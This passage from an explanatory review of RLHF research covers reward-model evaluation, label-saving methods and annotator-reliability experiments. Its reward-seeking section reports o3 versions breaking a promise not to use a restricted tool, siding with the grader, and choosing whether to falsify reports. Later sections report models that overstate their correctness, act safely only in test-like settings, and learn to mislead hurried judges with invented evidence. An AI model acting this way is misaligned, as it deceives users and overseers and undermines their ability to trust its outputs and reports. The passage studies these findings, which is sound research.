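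Developers commonly test a reward model by measuring how often it correctly predicts human choices on pairs it was not trained on. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model had little room to improve on this measure. On news summaries, it agreed with annotators 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as annotators agreed with each other (66.9%). Doubling the training data raised accuracy on Reddit summaries by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8.

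Agreement with annotators is an incomplete guide to the quality of the trained model, partly because training changes the responses that need scoring. ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, agreed with annotators about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation-only models but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the feedback-trained model. A developer who had tested ROUGE only on the earlier summaries would have overestimated its accuracy on the later ones. The reward models agreed with annotators on 62% of comparisons between the later summaries.

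The average also doesn't show which mistakes a reward model makes. When annotators made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people preferred it (84.1%). When the improvement also made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Training can exploit a consistent error, so of two equally accurate reward models, one that errs at random is safer to train against than one that consistently overrates length.

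### Better on new tasks, but less varied

Feedback training seems to carry over to unfamiliar material. The models trained to summarise Reddit posts wrote good summaries of news articles, nearly matching a model of the same size trained on news. Their summaries were about half as long, though, which makes the comparison difficult. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although both were rare in its preference training.

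In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues (not the team that wrote the literature review) reported that models trained with RLHF handled inputs unlike their training data better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, but produced less diverse outputs. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also lists low variety among the method's limitations. It adds that before RLHF, a model's probabilities often match how frequently it is right, but afterwards they may not.

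Training on human feedback can make a model's output less varied, partly because of the training objective. When the KL penalty is weak, a model can learn to give the answer that 73% of annotators prefer almost every time. According to research cited in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), reinforcing good answers narrows a model's output, while penalising bad ones preserves its variety.

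Win rates cannot detect a loss of variety, because an annotator sees only one response from each model and cannot tell whether the next 50 would be nearly identical. In the final evaluation of the Reddit summaries, every model chose its most probable word at each step, so variety could not affect the result. Variety hardly matters for a summary, but it does matter when someone asks for five ideas for reviving a career and gets five versions of one idea. Of the customer prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model, 46% asked for generated text, such as a story, and another 11% asked for brainstorming.

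### Learning the goal or learning the grader

A model can also produce the right responses because it is trying to score well rather than to help users. The two aims lead to identical behavior as long as helping earns a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

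They generated thousands of fictional papers, memos and news articles stating that the grader rewards one coding style and that users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. The more each copy adopts the style it believes the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking the model is. Documents about the grader alone would have made the results ambiguous, because a model might reasonably infer that users want the same style. To check the method, the team trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

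They then applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that trained for capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little.

Another test had the model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, which it then needed to finish its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports a similar pattern when the model had to choose whether to falsify regulatory reports.

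These results apply to human feedback only by analogy. The documents described a grader that scores work automatically, and the tests covered coding and honesty. A reward model fitted to human choices is also a grader, and Højmark and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most aware of what earns reward in conversation.

The effect also does not appear in every model. In December 2026, a researcher writing as vigji tried to reproduce it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find it. The test used Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on automatic checks. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this does not refute the o3 result, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

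In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They argue that addressing the root cause of a trait depends on identifying those pressures. More varied training may be one of them, since it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge in the toy mathematical model of *Physics of RL*. Developers usually respond to a model that has learned the wrong goal by training it on a wider range of cases. If the toy result holds for real models, this could strengthen the reward-seeking they want to remove.

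### Judging success by the same preferences

Most of the win rates above come from the training annotators themselves or from people who share their standards. Stiennon and colleagues taught annotators their own standard for a good summary, then asked annotators to evaluate the results. OpenAI's contractors supplied InstructGPT's training data and judged its responses. A high win rate in these experiments shows that the model learned to write what such people choose. If they tend to miss errors that are stated confidently, the model can learn to make them and its win rate will still rise.

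Ouyang and colleagues partly tested for this by recruiting annotators who had produced none of the training data. These new annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 individuals. But new annotators can still share the original annotators' blind spots. This matters less for the tone of a condolence letter, where quality is largely a matter of readers' preferences, than for a tax calculation, which can be wrong even if every annotator likes it.

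The best reply to the charge of circularity is that some gains appear on measures other than people's preferences between responses. TruthfulQA tests factual claims, and the standard language tests on which Bai and colleagues reported gains have fixed answers. InstructGPT's lower rate of invented information is also fairly good evidence, because whether a detail appears in the source text is a much narrower question than which response is better. But Ouyang and colleagues' headline figures on truthfulness and invention use plain GPT-3 as the control, so they measure the combined effect of demonstrations and preferences rather than the effect of preferences alone.

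Independent measures can also mislead. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models in four test environments learned shortcuts, such as overstating their own correctness or behaving safely only when a situation resembled a test, sometimes while their ordinary scores held steady or improved. In the o3 experiment, the late version broke its promise 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, less often than the early version did under either belief. Testing both versions only under that belief would have suggested that further training had made the model more honest.

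## Training experiments: getting more from fewer human labels

The experiments on summaries and assistants each used tens of thousands of human comparisons, many of which probably taught the reward model very little. Once it has learned that people prefer a practical answer about a deposit to an off-topic one, another label confirming this adds almost nothing. Researchers have therefore tried to choose comparisons more carefully, leave the easy ones to a model, and learn more from each human comparison. These methods can greatly reduce the number of human labels needed, but they risk favoring the majority's preferences, because the easiest labels to do without are those a model can already predict, and it may predict the majority's answer best.

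### Choosing what to ask

In offline RLHF, the developer collects all the comparisons before training begins, using responses from the starting model, while in online RLHF the developer keeps collecting them during training, using responses from the model as it changes.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, combined online training with a method for picking informative questions. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model in rounds of 64 prompts:

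1. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The algorithm selects two of the 16 and obtains a choice between them.
3. The 64 new choices update the reward model.
4. The reward model's scores update the language model, which then writes the responses for the next round.

To select the two responses, the algorithm needs to know what the reward model has yet to learn. The researchers attached 100 small networks to it, each with different random starting values. All of them learn from the same choices, so they tend to agree where there is plenty of data and to differ where there is little. The algorithm picks the pair on which their predictions vary most:

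$$(Y_*,Y'_*) = \arg\max_{Y,\,Y'}\ \operatorname{Var}_z\big[\,p_z(Y \succ Y' \mid X)\,\big]$$

Here $p_z$ is the probability that network $z$ gives to $Y$ beating $Y'$ on prompt $X$. If all 100 networks give 50%, the variance is zero. If half give 10% and half give 90%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, and a label would help show which half is right. For a prompt to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

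The other new element is an "affirmative nudge", a small positive number added to the training signals for both responses in a pair. Without the nudge, a response that the reward model gives a 73% chance of beating its rival receives a signal of 0.73 − 0.5 = +0.23, and the rival receives −0.23. With a nudge of 0.01, for example, the signals would be +0.24 and −0.22, so training would slightly reinforce the model's own responses overall. Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse, and the nudge prevented this without slowing learning. A possible reason is that lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of others, including text that nobody has judged.

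With fewer than 20,000 choices, the full method matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000. However, the choices came from a simulated annotator rather than people. The simulator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and used that probability to pick one at random. The same simulator then calculated the win rates on 1,000 new prompts.

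The simulator is much larger than the model being trained, so its judgements are fairly hard to learn. But all its inconsistency is random, like that of the wavering population described earlier. The tenfold gain therefore shows how quickly the method learns one complicated set of preferences, and it may be smaller or larger with human labellers who disagree with one another.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, in which one million choices would achieve what otherwise takes a billion. They extrapolated this by fitting the curve $w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$ to each method's win rates, where $n$ is the number of choices, and extending both curves. A billion is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment, so a small error in $b$ would change the projection enormously. The measured gain is already impressive, since they put the gains in earlier work at between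 two and five times.

### When random questions do as well

A month later, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported a contrary result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They compared active with random selection in online DPO, using four models of up to seven billion parameters and AI judges in place of people. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate and took about 20 times as long per cycle. They suggest that when a capable model writes fresh responses at every step, random pairs are already varied enough to learn from.

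The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the methods differ. Oh and colleagues tested one selection rule. It first takes the prompts where the model is least certain what to write, then the pairs whose implied scores differ most, which are those where the model already predicts a clear winner. The Google DeepMind method picks pairs on which its predictions disagree. The team also found that training without a separate reward model, as in DPO, was not competitive.

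Active selection did help in one case where training was unstable. When the smallest Gemma model was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, some runs collapsed and lost much of their accuracy on standard tests, while runs with selected pairs stayed stable. Win rates did not reflect this loss, since some models won more than 90% of comparisons scored by a weak judge while their accuracy on those tests fell by over 10%.

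Theory also shows that a poor rule for choosing which responses to compare can waste human labels. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) consider a case with one good response and two equally poor ones. An existing method favours responses whose scores are uncertain relative to a benchmark response. If the good response is the benchmark, the method compares the two poor ones with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the good one. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the model remains far from optimal for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of the scores divided by $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty. If that ratio is 10, this takes about 11,000 rounds. They propose comparing a response from the current model with one from the previous round's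 model instead. The proof covers a short, fixed list of responses, which is far simpler than language.

Evidence from real human labels is thinner. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) simulated active selection on Anthropic's published comparisons by revealing the recorded labels in batches of 50. Uncertainty sampling, which selects the pairs for which the reward model's predictions are least certain, initially did worse than the paper's own method but later nearly matched it. One would expect this, because an untrained reward model's uncertainty estimates are unreliable. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) recommends different ways of pairing responses depending on whether labels are scarce or plentiful.

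### Leaving the easy cases to a model

A developer can also replace most of the human labels with AI feedback. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 to train models to be harmless. It starts from a list of written principles.

1. A model answers a provocative prompt, criticises its answer in the light of a principle, and rewrites it.
2. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers.
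3. The new model writes pairs of responses, and a model chooses the one that better follows a principle.
4. A reward model learns from these choices, together with human choices about helpfulness, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

The last two steps are an example of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. People still influence the result through the principles and the helpfulness labels, but they no longer judge each harmful response.

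How well AI labels work depends on the task. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label two public datasets, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and OpenAI's Reddit summaries, then corrected selected labels with human ones. The method trains a reward model on the AI labels and ranks the pairs by how strongly the model supports each label. AI labels near the top are probably right, while those near the bottom conflict with the reward model, usually because the pair is hard or the label is wrong. Human labels replace the AI labels near the bottom, each counting four times in the next round of training, and the cycle repeats. At the very bottom, where the conflict is strongest, the method reverses the AI label without using a human label.

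The table shows how often a model trained with DPO on each set of labels beat the model it started from, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels used for training | Dialogues | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with 6–7% human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, with 6–7% human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, as recorded | 51.0% | 59.4% |
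| All human, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |

AI labels alone did nearly as well as human ones on summaries but produced no improvement on dialogues, where the selected human labels made a large difference.

The last row affects the whole experiment. Before starting, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the recorded human labels and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. They treated the resulting labels as the truth and used them as the "human" corrections. They did this because public datasets contain many mistakes, and cleaning did raise the win rates. But suppose the annotators are the population divided 73 to 27, and each judges a different pair of the same kind. A reward model trained on their labels will favour A, and the cleaning step will change all 27 choices of B to A. The win rate could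 not reveal this loss, because for dialogues the judge was told to give the ranking that "the majority of humans would give". The experiment shows that 6% of the labels can recover a consensus that a reward model had already extracted from all of them.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined human and AI work on a much larger scale, reducing 40 million preference pairs to 26 million for training reward models. People checked a small core of pairs. AI judges then labelled others after being shown similar human-checked examples, and reward models helped to filter the rest. In a test of a single round, filtering new data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be noise. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points, and showing the AI judges similar human-checked examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points. The judges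 were models from 2025 or earlier, so stronger ones may have narrowed the gap with human filtering.

Another approach has the model label the questions it answers consistently. In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each question several times, treated its most frequent answer as chosen and its rarest as rejected, and sent questions with scattered answers to a trusted source. Because a model can repeat the same mistake, they also sent some consistent answers to that source when the questions were unlike those the model had already answered correctly. After four rounds, one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 23.5% to 43.6%, compared with 34.6% for random selection.

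The paper also includes a theorem on when such mixtures help. If $N_o$ labels are correct, and $N_{ai}$ AI labels are each wrong with probability $\epsilon$, adding the AI labels shrinks the model's shortfall from the best possible result by a factor of at least

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{N_{ai}\,(1-2\epsilon)^2}{N_o}}$$

If AI labels are wrong 20% of the time, each is therefore worth $(1-0.4)^2 = 0.36$ of a correct label. Adding 10,000 such labels to 1,000 correct ones would cut the shortfall by more than half.

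The formula makes the strong assumption that errors are random. GPT-4o's accuracy on the dialogues was about 75%, so its labels for all 161,000 pairs should have been worth about 39,000 correct ones. Yet training on them produced no measurable improvement, which suggests that its errors were systematic. Self-agreement is also a better guide in mathematics, where a frequent answer is often right, than in matters of taste. A model that always gives the same side of a political argument agrees with itself perfectly, but that doesn't show that its answer is better.

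### Learning more from each judgement

A preference label covers a whole response, even when a single sentence decided the choice. In 2023 Wu and colleagues asked annotators to mark the faulty passages and say what was wrong with them. They trained separate reward models to detect different kinds of fault, so that training could penalize the language model for the specific sentence that caused the problem. If the four-step answer about the deposit misstates one deadline, training can penalize that error without discouraging the other three steps.

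Written explanations also carry more information, but how useful it is depends on what is being predicted. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* tested this on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which each annotator gives a choice, a score and written reasons. The choice alone provided most of the information needed to predict which response the majority preferred, and the scores and reasons added little. The reasons were much more useful for predicting how strongly an annotator felt. Explanations can also show why someone disagreed with the majority, which a test of predicting the majority's choice doesn't measure, so the first result doesn't mean that they are redundant.

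Giving annotators better information and tools can help more than asking them for a richer form of answer. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators filter similar batches of data in three ways. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the reward model gained 0.4 points. When they also saw a description of the task, the qualities a user would want and a guideline written for that particular pair, it gained 1.1. With a full protocol that required them to look up facts and allowed them to consult other AI models, it gained 3.2. A model drafted the guidelines, which work much like rubrics. The gains are measured per batch of data, so they don't account for the extra time annotators spend checking facts.

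Much of the improvement probably came from questions whose answers annotators could look up. Clearer criteria help less when people disagree about how to apply them, as the psychiatrists did even with a shared rubric.

### What the savings are worth

The table applies Lambert's prices to the 161,000 dialogue pairs, at $1 to $10 per human label and a full cent per AI label.

| Plan | Human labels | AI labels | Cost of labels |
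|---|---|---|---|
| People label everything | 161,000 | 0 | $161,000 to $1.61 million |
| A model labels everything | 0 | 161,000 | $1,610 |
| A model labels everything and people correct 6% | 9,660 | 161,000 | About $11,000 to $98,000 |

The mixed plan costs about a fifteenth as much as the human one, and almost all of that still pays human labelers, so making AI labels cheaper would save little more. The estimate leaves out computing costs, which matter for methods that retrain a reward model several times. It also assumes that selected pairs cost no more than average ones. They probably cost more, because hard comparisons take longer and may need specialists.

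### What happens to contested cases

Routing preserves human influence on contested questions only if a model can tell which questions are contested. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking models to predict what share of annotators would give each answer on tasks that included hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses. On items where between a third and a half of annotators dissented, reasoning models trained with automatic checks predicted the split better than comparable chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the chat models to reason step by step usually improved their predictions. The reasoning models came from the DeepSeek-R1 family, so newer ones may differ, but the result is a reason to doubt that a model that is better at solving problems will automatically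 be better at noticing disagreement.

Annotators' disagreement may be hard to predict from the responses alone. In the HelpSteer3 analysis, a simple statistical model given only the two responses explained about 10% of the variation in disagreement, and less than 1% in the general-purpose part of the data. A stronger model would probably do better. Developers could instead send people the items on which several AI annotators disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of AI annotators gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of items in a safety dataset. But the paper also cites earlier findings that AI annotators disagree less than people do, so this method would miss some items on which people disagree.

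When a model labels a contested item, its label is likely to resemble the majority's. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models generally agreed more closely with the majority vote of three human coders than with the coders individually. This is weak evidence of bias towards the majority, because voting also removes careless errors. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that agreement between models and people depended mainly on how much the people disagreed among themselves, and much less on their demographic group. The models did not consistently side with one group, which is partly reassuring. The effect of disagreement is partly arithmetic, because no single label can match more than half of an evenly divided group.

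Active selection can also fail in the opposite way, by asking for too many labels on contested items. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point out that standard methods assume each item has one true label. Uncertainty sampling picks the items whose labels are hardest to predict. If people are evenly divided on an item, its label stays unpredictable however much data the model has, so the method keeps spending money on such items while treating each answer as the truth. The 100 networks in the Google DeepMind method avoid that waste, because they can all learn that a pair is evenly split. But the reward model then gives the two responses nearly equal scores, just as it would if people had no preference between them.

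Gruber and colleagues describe a better rule, which uses a model trained to predict how much annotators will disagree. The system collects labels for the items where its own uncertainty differs most from that prediction. They also recommend allowing several labels per item and choosing which annotators give them. *ACTOR* (2023) chose annotators using a model with a separate output for each one, and it reduced labelling costs while still modelling individual views. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) selected annotators to balance majority and minority opinions, and tested this approach on hate speech, moral values and safety judgements. Both systems classify text, and applying them to a chat assistant would require repeated access to known annotators.

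The worry about lost disagreement is therefore well founded, but the main results of the label-saving experiments are averages, which can rise even if a model gets worse for people in the minority. A direct test would train one model on all the human labels and another on a reduced set, then compare them on a dataset such as MultiPref, which keeps several people's judgements of each pair. Keeping more of the disagreement in training would also add fairly little to the cost. If the developer in the table also paid five people to judge each of 2,000 contested pairs, the total would rise to between $21,000 and $198,000, still about an eighth of the cost of having people label everything once.

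## Controlled experiments on annotators: what changes their answers

Methods that use fewer human labels treat each label they do collect as correct, although the same annotator might have given a different one if the task had looked different. Researchers test this by changing one feature of the task or the text and measuring how much the judgements change.

### Rating or comparing

If people rate response A five out of seven and response B four, one would expect them to choose A over B. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with 26 crowdworkers. Thirteen rated 1,000 responses from a small model, one at a time. The other thirteen saw the same responses as 500 pairs and either chose the better response in each pair or called the two equal. The researchers combined three people's answers for each item and converted the ratings into choices.

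The two formats conflicted on 59.4% of pairs. Most of these conflicts were mild, with a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The formats produced opposite winners on 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner. They matched on only 40.6% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected from two unrelated sets of answers with the same proportions of ties and wins.

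The main weakness is that different people used each format, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 judge in both formats, and its answers conflicted on 58% of pairs. This suggests format matters even with a single judge, although only about 9% of the model's answers were reversals. The researchers recorded a tie whenever the model's choice changed with the order of the responses, which accounts for many of its ties.

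The format also affected which model looked best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses to a prompt. Human annotators judged the picks against an older OpenAI model's responses. When they compared responses directly, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's picks won 39.2%. When they rated each response separately, the rating-trained model led by less than one percentage point. A lead that small could be chance on 553 prompts, so only the comparisons showed a clear winner. A developer who collects comparisons and then evaluates with comparisons may therefore see a larger improvement than ratings would show.

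Neither ratings nor pairwise comparisons are clearly more reliable. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had 16 students rate German-to-English translations on a five-point scale and 14 others compare pairs of them. Some items appeared twice so the researchers could measure each student's consistency. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between students was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Students' agreement with themselves averaged 0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for comparisons, but with so few students that difference could be chance. In both formats, students agreed with themselves more than with each other, so some of the disagreement between them came from stable differences in judgment, not just inconsistency.

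Ratings, unlike comparisons, could be corrected for some students being harsher than others. Adjusting for each student's average and spread raised agreement between students to 0.28. Reward models trained on the adjusted ratings also tracked translation quality better than those trained on comparisons. The result may not carry over to chat responses, because a translation has a source text to check it against. The researchers had also chosen pairs that differed widely in quality, which should have made comparing them easier than usual.

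### Confident wording and missed errors

Neither format shows which qualities an annotator was judging. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to score 900 texts for overall quality and another group to check the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstating material from the prompt lowered it much less. Harmful content and poor grammar had no measurable effect, but they appeared in under 1% of the texts, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

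The researchers then varied the tone of the responses by giving the models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of the resulting 1,500 texts, a second looked for errors, and a third confirmed that the tone had changed as intended. The researchers themselves checked 300 texts for each error type to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

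| Tone requested | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by researchers | Misstatements of the prompt found by crowdworkers | Misstatements of the prompt found by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive texts, but crowdworkers reported the fewest there. Complex language had little effect on how many errors crowdworkers reported. Assertive texts also tended to get higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be because good answers sound more confident.

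The "true" rates come from people who knew the hypothesis and checked only about 50 to 60 texts for each tone. The instructions also changed more than tone, since cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them £0.60 to check two texts for all the errors. Median pay came to over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes.

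Another manipulation in the same project avoids the problem of changing the text by sometimes showing a response beside a prompt it didn't belong to. This makes the response irrelevant but doesn't make any of its statements false, and the instructions were to judge facts independently of the prompt. Crowdworkers still marked such responses as less factual. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts. Separate scores for accuracy, tone and relevance may therefore be less independent than they appear.

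### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They compared people's judgements of answers from two models, before and after training. They hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, who had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes to judge each short program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

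The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one against a reward model fitted to chatbot users' votes and the other against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar answers. For programs, they rewarded passing two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked code. In all three cases, people approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

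| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, chatbot users' votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

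In the second row, annotators made more mistakes after the model was trained than they would have by tossing a coin. The model's wrong answers had become more coherent, with more persuasive evidence, some of it invented, and its wrong programs had become harder to read. Annotators put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spending slightly more time on the trained version's programs.

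In the over-optimisation experiment with summaries, people could see that quality was falling, but in Wen and colleagues' experiment people were misled too. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the other models to mislead people.

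The experiment's main weakness is its time limit. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read, so annotators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. No group had unlimited time. The experiment also used models of seven billion parameters and tasks with a single right answer. It is strong evidence that training can exploit hurried judges, but the exact rates probably do not apply to a professional who can check every claim.

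### Choices swapped in secret

Sometimes annotators fail to notice that the answer in front of them is not the one they chose, an effect called choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment, psychologists asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped some of the chosen photographs, and then asked the participants to explain their choices. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

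Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the test with pairs of AI responses. Fifty crowdworkers each judged 20 pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. After ten of the 20 choices, a new page showed one response, described it as the one they had selected, and asked why it was better. On four of those ten pages, the response shown was the one they had rejected. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

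Some of their explanations closely matched the response they had not chosen. One participant had chosen an answer about how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Across all 200 swaps, 21% of explanations drew on the substituted response and 35.5% were too vague to match to either response.

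But 34.5% of the explanations matched the response that the participant had originally chosen. The people who wrote them had apparently kept their original reasons, even though they did not report the switch. Nine participants described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards but had not objected to any of their swaps, perhaps because they thought it was a technical fault or worried about their pay. The number of detections also depended on AI models that read the explanations and recorded a detection only when someone explicitly mentioned a switch.

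Missing a swap does not show that someone had no preference, because a person can prefer the clearer of two answers and forget its wording seconds later. To notice the swap, they must remember which of two similar texts they picked, with only one now on the screen, and be willing to contradict what the page says. Still, the results suggest that many of the preferences were weak or formed on the spot. Participants also agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above chance, though stable differences between people could equally explain this.

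Asking people to repeat a choice is a more direct test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when their first preference was slight. Ignoring ties, people who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time would be expected to agree with themselves at this rate. That is a real but unsteady preference, though ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

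Wu also tested whether AI judges would do better. Fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, chose between responses and gave their reasons. The experimenter then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other response. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. This test was easier than the human one because each model could still read its earlier answer in the conversation. When that answer contained only the choice, four models became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

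Most of the models switched their choice when the experimenter openly disagreed. In a separate condition, the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but called the other response much better and suggested reconsidering. Among the 13 models that received this version correctly, the median switching rate was 91.4%. Keeping a record of the choice therefore did not prevent switching, which matters wherever a developer lets an AI judge see someone else's opinion before it answers.

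In the last experiment, Wu tested how unreliable labels affect reward models by training two small models, with 86 million and two billion parameters, on data with up to half of the labels randomly reversed. Reversing about 16% of labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. Accuracy on new pairs was much less sensitive. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who monitored accuracy alone would probably not notice the problem.

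The Bradley–Terry model predicts much of the shrinking gap that Wu treats as hidden damage. Suppose that 90% of annotators choose A, which gives a gap of about 2.2. If a fifth of the labels are then reversed at random, 74% favor A and the gap falls to about 1.0. The reward model still ranks A first, with appropriately lower confidence. In RLHF, a developer could offset a uniform shrinkage by reducing the KL penalty's strength, $\beta$, in proportion.

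Reversed labels do more harm when they fall mainly on close pairs. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, both reward models lost nearly all their signal, while reversing the clearest 30% did much less damage. This is a severe test, because an annotator unsure about a close pair would pick the "wrong" response only about half the time. Wu also used the reward models to select the best of up to 64 responses. With half of the labels reversed, the selected responses were no better than random picks, even though the reward model's scores for them kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

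In the human experiment, Wu swapped the responses after participants had chosen, and 91% of the swaps went unreported. A normal annotation platform would have recorded the original click, so this figure does not estimate the share of wrong labels in real datasets. Estimating that share requires repeated choices, ideally from many more than ten people.

### Changing the annotation task

A better task design might improve people's answers, for example by making long responses easier to compare. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface that splits each response into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims across the two responses. In a trial with 160 crowdworkers, the interface raised accuracy by 4.7%, and by 6.4% when people were unsure of their answer, but each judgement took an average of 18 seconds longer.

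Here "accuracy" means agreement with the labels in Anthropic's dataset, so the gain is only as meaningful as those labels. Shi and colleagues also say the interface is poorly suited to judging tone, style or how well a text holds together. For the deposit question, it might help annotators notice that only one response gives a deadline, but not decide which sounds kinder.

Instructions can also direct people's attention. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, annotators who first checked a text for specific errors gave overall scores that correlated more strongly with those errors than other annotators' scores did. A checklist can thus keep annotators from neglecting factual errors, but it also changes what the overall score measures. If the list leaves out warmth, annotators may give warmth less weight than users would.

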